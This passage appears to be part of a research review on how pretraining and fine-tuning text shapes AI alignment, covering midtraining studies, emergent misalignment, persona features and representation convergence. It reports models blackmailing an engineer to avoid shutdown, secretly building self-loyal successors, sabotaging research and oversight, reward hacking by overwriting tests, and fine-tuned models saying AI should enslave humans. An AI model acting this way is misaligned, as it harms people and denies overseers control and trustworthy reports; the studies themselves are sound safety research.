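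The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

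All four models had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the models were also instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched questions |
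|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (default) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. Post-training narrowed the gap between this model and the default from 36 points to about 25. The imprint hypothesis predicts this kind of lasting difference.

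Training on the bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Yet after post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the default model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, as some work on toxic text has found. They have no clear explanation for why this model also became more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples.

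Guessing may also distort the comparison with the default. A model that always picks the first option would score 50%, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The default model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, both before and after post-training, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion about the format more than expectations about how AIs behave. The result for the good examples is much more reliable, because guessing can't explain a score of 9%.

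Bad examples did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them late. In further versions of the model, they added about 500 million tokens of the artificial documents either only during midtraining or only in a short stage after it. With bad examples, these models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, and 42% and 43% afterwards, compared with the default's 34%. Good examples added in the last stage brought the rate below 1%, but it rose to 9% after post-training, or 15% without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Text added late changed the base models most, but post-training also undid more of that change.

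Little of the post-training in this experiment targeted the behaviour the questions measure. Its safety examples mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests from users rather than to give up power or accept shutdown. It also included no reinforcement learning, and the researchers trained each model only once. The result therefore shows that an effect of pretraining can survive post-training aimed mostly at other behaviour.

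### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of text on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from Tice and colleagues' collection (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on example answers and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

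On Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, the model trained with good documents did best of the three and the one trained with bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study.

The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. OpenAI's seven chat tests included checks for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on good and bad documents differed on only two of the seven. The model trained on good documents behaved better in the blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. In agent tests, where a model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

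OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient, which helped the models learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This would also fit the odd result in the smaller models, where bad examples throughout pretraining led to better conduct after post-training. If so, the text has a lasting effect, but that effect depends more on what the documents are about than on whether the AI in them behaves well.

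### What could explain the disagreement

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| When the documents came | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, or only late | Only in midtraining |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million when late | About 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | Example answers and preference pairs, with some safety examples | Example answers and reinforcement learning, with no safety training |
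| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The tests are probably the most important difference. Both groups found effects in the same direction on the questions they shared. Tice and colleagues did not run agent tests because their models were too weak, so we don't know whether the effect would have appeared there. Their documents and questions also came from the same scenarios, so a model could learn which answer an AI gives in those scenarios without becoming more honest when it writes code.

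The timing and amount of the documents explain less of the difference between the two results than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' late versions were trained on only 500 million tokens of documents, and the ones with good examples still did far better than the default after post-training. However, OpenAI's 340 million tokens were probably a smaller share of its model's total training data. OpenAI says this may not have been enough, and that adding the documents earlier might work better.

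Reinforcement learning could have weakened the effect, since a model that practises on thousands of problems learns from its own successful answers and may rely less on how documents describe AIs. OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering, so they could draw on other things they had learned, whereas the smaller models had to pick a letter immediately. Finally, OpenAI's models chose the aligned action much more often to begin with, which left less room for good documents to improve them.

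The two studies can't separate these explanations because their designs differ in all of these ways at once. Researchers could test the role of reinforcement learning, for example, by applying it to Tice and colleagues' four models and asking the same questions again.

### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why pretraining might outlast post-training, which is that it involves far more text. They call the effect elasticity. A pretrained model tends to keep the distribution it learned first (resistance), and the further post-training has moved it, the faster it returns when later training pushes the other way (rebound). They compare training datasets to springs joined end to end:

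F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how much further a small amount of new training moves the model from that dataset's distribution. F is the same for every dataset, just as springs joined end to end all carry the same force and the stiffest one stretches least. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the post-training text, the new training should move the model roughly 1,000 times as far from what it learned in post-training as from what it learned in pretraining.

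"Language Models Resist Alignment" tested whether fine-tuned models rebound toward their pretrained behavior. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples initially scored higher for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. If this holds generally, more capable models should keep more of their pretraining.

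But unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so a decline in safety after training on them doesn't show that a model is returning to its earlier behaviour. Training on neutral material is a better test. Tice and colleagues trained their post-trained models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their levels after post-training, so there was no sign of elasticity.

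The evidence that models resist later training also has a weakness. Ji and colleagues saved versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on answers written by another. Loss was lower when a later version learned from an earlier one's answers than the other way round (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on one dataset), and they conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But loss includes the entropy of the text as well as the model's distance from it, so the earlier version's answers may simply have been more predictable.

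The theory also treats all the training text as one collection, in which order makes no difference. In practice, order matters a great deal. Tice and colleagues' base models changed more from a few hundred million tokens at the end of training than from ten times as much text spread throughout.

### The case that post-training matters more

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes nearly the opposite view to elasticity. The essay, written when Claude 4 was current, calls pretraining a "minority influence" on whether a model is aligned. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developer trained it to be, not like a robot from a film. It also shares Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which most people who write on the web care less about. When Claude does something its developer did not intend, such as flattering users,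 the cause is usually something post-training rewarded.

The essay predicts that pretraining will matter even less in future, because developers are spending a growing share of computing power on reinforcement learning, but it says there is no formal argument for equating share of computation with share of influence. Tice and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the two are equal, since 1% of the text made a large difference to how their models answered.

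Both sides of the dispute cite an earlier experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers wrote documents claiming that Claude often does this, without showing how. After a small Claude model was trained on them, its rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Training it instead on documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 2.9%.

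Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the most serious behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade the model's code. AI Futures Project takes this as evidence that even simple post-training is enough. It also points out that such documents are far more prominent in a dedicated training stage than scattered web pages would be.

But some milder effects persisted, including a tendency to tailor political answers to the user. Hu and colleagues also post-trained models until they showed very little reasoning about how to maximise reward, then rewarded them for cheating. The models that had been trained on text about Claude cheating then reasoned about maximising reward much more than the others. So post-training can hide an effect from ordinary tests while the earlier text still influences what the model learns next.

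A commenter on the essay at AI Futures Project raised a related objection, that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when it faces situations post-training did not cover. The commenter's example was chatbots that encourage users' delusions, as a false friend might in a play. One of the essay's writers replied that human raters' preference for friendly answers was a more likely cause. The commenter accepted that post-training had made the chatbots flatter people, but thought pretraining determined what else a flattering chatbot would do.

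### When post-training leaves gaps

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found support for the reader's view. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with few examples of a model using software tools. The researchers think the models therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

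The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the advantage from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it appears to, because blackmail was the one chat test on which OpenAI's good documents helped more than the bad ones. The studies also differed in method. In later reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the documents' effect, while OpenAI rewarded correct solutions to problems. Kutasov and colleagues' documents explained principles and character, whereas OpenAI's described an AI's choice in a particular scenario.

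Earlier training text can also affect what a model learns from ambiguous fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour was in their midtraining data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training overrides such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter required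 a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. For a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers, a similar change to the examples reduced how often it chose the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. So few examples could not have outweighed so much text if the size of a dataset determined its influence, as the spring analogy implies.

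After the change, the model could still recite the charter, and it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. Only its choices of crew had changed. Later training could therefore change a model's behavior while barely affecting its knowledge of people or its default statements about them.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents made a 34% difference to how often the model followed the charter after fine-tuning on examples, but only an 8% difference after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. These results make reinforcement learning a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's findings, though the task is artificial and the researchers trained most of their models only once.

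Training on text about good conduct also seems to offer little protection against later training in bad conduct. Tice and colleagues trained a model on good examples, but narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice still made it misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in Llama 3.3 70B after training on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

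### Early text or late text

Most developers would prefer to add documents late, because they can try several versions without repeating all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding them late captured most of the benefit. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clear advantage for starting early. They inserted short comments, in which an assistant reflects on the text according to a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only at the end, and both then had the same post-training.

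The model trained on the comments early followed the values more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its advantage in the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. Introducing the comments late worked at least as well for making models resist users' attempts to get around safety rules.

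The growing gap suggests that early text does not matter less as models become more capable, contrary to what the correction hypothesis would predict for slanted text. But the comparison involves only two model sizes, both far smaller than current commercial models, and the comments expressed values, which have no correct answer for a better model to discover. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the post-training answers did not match the character in the comments.

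### From AI systems to people

Text about AI is a small part of the web, so making an extra 1% of the training data about AI can greatly change what a model reads on the subject. People appear in almost every document, so the same amount of stories about cruel or generous strangers would be mixed with billions of other descriptions and should have much less effect on a model's overall picture of people.

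The effects of documents about AI were also fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality questionnaire and found that the artificial documents hardly changed scores for broad traits such as agreeableness and extraversion. The good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and callousness, but post-training removed most of the differences between models. By analogy, a collection heavy in crime reports might change a model's predictions about strangers in dark streets but not about neighbours or colleagues.

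Other differences would make a slant about people last longer. The slant runs through all of pretraining, where Minder and colleagues found the more durable effects. Post-training also concentrates on how the assistant should behave, and probably contains few examples that correct a model's estimate of how often strangers return lost wallets. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models fall back on pretraining where later training has gaps, this is likely to happen with their beliefs about ordinary human behaviour.

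Post-training can still change those beliefs indirectly. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B described the world as less safe than its base version did, though Meta presumably did not intend this. A direct test would repeat Tice and colleagues' design with text about people, for example by adding crime reports to one model's pretraining data and diaries to another's. After post-training, both models would predict the results of real field experiments.

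## Can narrow fine-tuning change a model's general outlook?

Baines and colleagues needed only 164 examples to change how a model assigned ships' crews, but its answers still expressed a preference for rules over profit. Fine-tuning can have broader effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it hostile to people in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A peer-reviewed version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

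### Insecure code and hostile answers

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the article. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When it was asked for philosophical thoughts, its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. Some of its other answers gave harmful or violent advice.

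Two control experiments narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another team, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, so fine-tuning on code alone does not produce it. The effect also did not appear when the same kind of insecure code was framed as educational, so the flaws produced it only when the user had no reason to want them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make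 money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The earlier training answers came from a language model told to be wrong, and their wording might have passed on some of that model's hostility. A reward is a single number, so it could not have passed on hostility in this way.

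The hostility is "broad" in that it reaches many subjects, but it need not appear in most answers. Betley and colleagues also asked questions that might bring it out. Wang and colleagues used 44 of these questions, and only about three asked for opinions on humans, such as what is worst about them. An assistant that wants to enslave people has expressed an attitude towards them, not an estimate of how often they lie or steal. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a model speaks and behaves by default than of what it can work out.

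### What an example implies about its author

How bad behaviour spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia. Marks and colleagues explain it with their persona selection model, in which post-training selects one of the characters learned in pretraining. They expect training on an example to make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Somebody who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious or playing a joke than to be a competent and ethical assistant. Malicious people do other malicious things, so the assistant's answers change on other subjects too.

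In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence:

odds of malicious to helpful, after = odds before × P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful)

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious programmer leaves a flaw in half of all programs while a helpful one does so in 1%. These numbers are invented. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so they are 2.5 to 1 after two flawed programs and 125 to 1 after three. Each secure program roughly halves the odds.

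If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. This matches the result of the educational control. Developers can exploit this through inoculation prompting, which means rewriting the requests in the training data to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

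The same reasoning applies to changes unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues describe a model that, after training to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did from 1876 to 1889. The model apparently inferred a nineteenth-century speaker from the bird names and answered other questions as that speaker would. It presumably still encoded the fact that there are now 50 states. A narrow set of examples can thus replace a model's default picture of the world without teaching it any new facts.

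### Finding the character inside the model

To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, as Mahran and Simbeck did with their model of nineteenth-century novels. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed some of its pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. Then they compared each feature's average activity on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

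The strongest feature is called the "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the set examined.

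Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long satirical passages of terrible advice. Some of what looks like a dark outlook may therefore be sarcasm, especially in models trained on obviously wrong answers, which gave more absurd replies than those trained on subtle errors. A more direct clue is that o3-mini, a reasoning model, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" after being rewarded for wrong answers.

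Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on misalignment, so steering with them unsurprisingly works. It is more telling that the features come from ordinary pretraining text and recur in models fine-tuned on different subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model has been trained, then compares the effects of intervening on them with those of intervening on random directions. This is better evidence that the character was there before the fine-tuning than a direction found in an already misaligned model.

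A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes safety training and exposes whatever was underneath, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives this some support. It found that misaligned fine-tuning weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity, and strengthened those for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

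But the erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. Before fine-tuning, this version gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same fine-tuning.

### How easily the change reverses

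Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with programming.

This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the persona account. In the invented example, it takes almost six secure programs to cancel one flawed program, so undoing 6,000 flawed programs would take more than 34,000 secure ones. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to treat fine-tuning as purely updating on evidence. Recent examples evidently affect the model far more than earlier ones, as they did in the pretraining experiments of Tice and colleagues. The results fit a looser version, in which fine-tuning changes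 which character the model uses by default and a little more training can change it back.

The recovery was also incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So the health advice seems to have removed the general hostility more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code that had produced it.

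Marks and colleagues also report a sign that post-training can affect more than what a model writes as the assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences should have been irrelevant, because the message was the user's and the coin flip was random. If preferences can distort predictions about a coin, they might also distort predictions about people. Outside the chat format, however, Claude usually writes much as a base model does.

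### Fine-tuning that stays narrow

Bad training examples do not always make a model hostile. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Mixing in good examples also limited the harm. In a set of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared only once subtly wrong health advice made up about a quarter of the answers, or insecure code about three-quarters. Adding good code may help because the mixture looks more like the work of a careless programmer than of a saboteur.

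Political views seem to spread less than malice. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which someone expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. They then asked the models direct political questions and broader questions about worldview, and gave them a separate task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift faded as the questions moved further from the training topics, although it still affected the gender-bias task. One would expect this pattern if the model learned a political character, since conservatives and liberals differ predictably on some subjects and hardly at all on others.

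In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on artificial documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on questions directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on other tasks did not change. The researchers conclude that training on someone's stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on documents that present beliefs as facts.

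Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies Claude's internal activity, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character broadly have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a practitioner's summary and not a measurement, but Anthropic has unusually good access to both the training and the results.

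### Advice that changed conduct

Kutasov and colleagues measured both a narrow and a broad effect in the same model. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and declines an unethical way of reaching it, but this barely helped. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better.

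| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate of misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Surprisingly, 3 million tokens of these conversations had as much effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test, even though the assistant faced no dilemma itself and had no software tools to misuse.

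The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many situations beyond the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test's, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

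The improvement also depended on a step before training, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to agree more closely with its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Kutasov and colleagues think the explanations caused the improvement by teaching a model why one action is better than another. This is consistent with the persona account, because many characters might decline to blackmail someone on a given occasion, but fewer would explain well why blackmail is wrong.

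### What makes an effect broad

The clearest difference between fine-tuning with broad effects and fine-tuning with narrow ones is how much the examples imply about the assistant's character. Examples of sabotage imply a good deal about it unless the user asked for the sabotage, in which case they imply very little. This may also explain why Kutasov and colleagues' documents about Claude's constitution changed the model's conduct, while their documents about factory farming changed only sentiment. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of such answers. Documents about farming don't describe how the assistant behaves. Most text about human behaviour is more like the farming documents, so training on a small amount of it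 would probably change what a model says about the people described without changing the model's conduct.

However, subject matter alone is not enough to change a model's general outlook. OpenAI's midtraining documents were about AI systems, but their effects mostly stayed close to the situations in the documents.

Narrow fine-tuning may also have broad effects partly because a broad change is sometimes easier to learn. A model could fit the insecure code by learning a special rule for Python requests, or by strengthening a malicious character it already has. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a popular account of one study, reports that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbance better. It adds that AI safety experts, surveyed before the experiments, failed to predict the broad effect. Their failure is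 a reason for caution about predicting the next such result, even though this one is easy to explain afterwards.

It is unknown whether larger models are more prone to broad effects. Betley and colleagues found the strongest effect in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, two of the more capable models they tried. But according to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion. These studies used different training data, so together they do not show a trend with model size.

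In theory, too, greater capability could make the effects broader or narrower. A more capable model should be better at inferring an author's character from a few examples, which would broaden the effects, but it should also be better at learning exactly when a behaviour applies, which would narrow them. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods' effects change with scale, though they saw improvements in every Claude model they applied them to from Opus 4.5 onwards. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like characters from pretraining, but they saw no sign of this in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

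## Do more capable models represent the world in the same way?

Most of the experiments so far gave models different text and looked for lasting differences between them. The correction hypothesis also predicts that models grow more alike as they improve, even if they learned from different text, because all of that text comes from the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that neural networks with different designs, data and training tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows and argue that models are increasingly recovering the objects.

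### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues mainly argue that the more tasks a model has to do well, the fewer representations will work for all of them. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs in photographs could rely on the shape of the ears, or on whether the background is a sofa or a lawn. If it also has to predict how the animal will move, the background no longer helps. Two models that do many tasks well therefore have fewer ways to differ, and predicting text from the whole web amounts to a great many tasks. Huh and colleagues add that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and that networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

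They also prove convergence for an idealised world made of separate events, in which every kind of data records each event completely. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. It does this best when its similarity score for two observations, a and b, equals the following quantity, apart from a constant:

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

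The score is positive when a and b occur together more often than by chance. If photographs and text both record every event completely, the probabilities are the same in both, so a model of photographs and a model of text learn the same similarities. Colours behave roughly this way. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from how often their names occur together in text. Both sets of similarities resembled those that people perceive.

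Text about people is an incomplete record. In the invented collection of passages about strangers, harm is far more common than in real encounters, so a model that matched the formula would associate strangers with harm much more strongly than it should. This is close to Resnik's argument about stereotypes. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly covers only complete records, and that models can't fully converge if they have access to different information.

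They expect larger models to keep the biases in their training data, but to reflect them more accurately and exaggerate them less. This prediction is close to the imprint hypothesis.

### Measuring neighbour overlap

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues gave both the same items and listed each item's nearest neighbours, meaning the items with the most similar internal activity. Suppose one model's two nearest neighbours for "nurse" are "doctor" and "hospital", and another's are "doctor" and "teacher". They share one of two, so the overlap for "nurse" is one half. The full score averages this over all items:

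overlap = average over items of (number of shared neighbours / k)

where k is the length of each list. The same method can compare a language model with a vision model. Each item is then a picture with its caption. The vision model's neighbours come from the pictures and the language model's from the captions.

Unrelated models also share some neighbours by chance. If each model's list contains an item's k nearest neighbours out of the n − 1 other items, any neighbour on the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the second. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

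Using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues tested how far language models and vision models agree on which items are similar. The better the language models of the time predicted text, the more they agreed with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that solved more tasks were more alike than the weaker ones.

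### Correcting for size

Better models are usually bigger, and size alone can raise some similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which this happens. One affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular alternative to neighbour overlap. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar every pair of items is, and adjust it so that its rows and columns average zero. If K and L are the two models' tables, then

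CKA = sum of (K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. But two unrelated models score above zero, by an amount that grows with d/n, where d is how many numbers describe each item and n is how many items there are. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, so they look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

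The other problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. They repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

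calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA rose steeply with the language model's capability (a correlation of 0.86). After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours.

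However, neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale, because neighbour overlap measures only which items are close, while CKA also depends on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted how many links two models had in common. This measures the overall arrangement without comparing distances. After the same calibration, more capable models still shared more links. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links or the distances to shared neighbours to match closely, the scores fell and the trend flattened. The models therefore agree fairly well on which items are related, but much less on how strongly.

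*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible kinds of agreement from weak to strong, and points out that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind while neighbour overlap is near the weakest.

In a model's picture of people, the strength of an association can matter more than its existence. Any model of English text will associate "nurse" with "woman" to some degree. Whether the model has a stereotype depends largely on how strong that association is, and models differ most in the strength of their associations.

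### More items and newer models

With only 1,024 items, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item because the set contains nothing else similar. If a collection contains only one picture of a car, that picture will be the nearest neighbour of any other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

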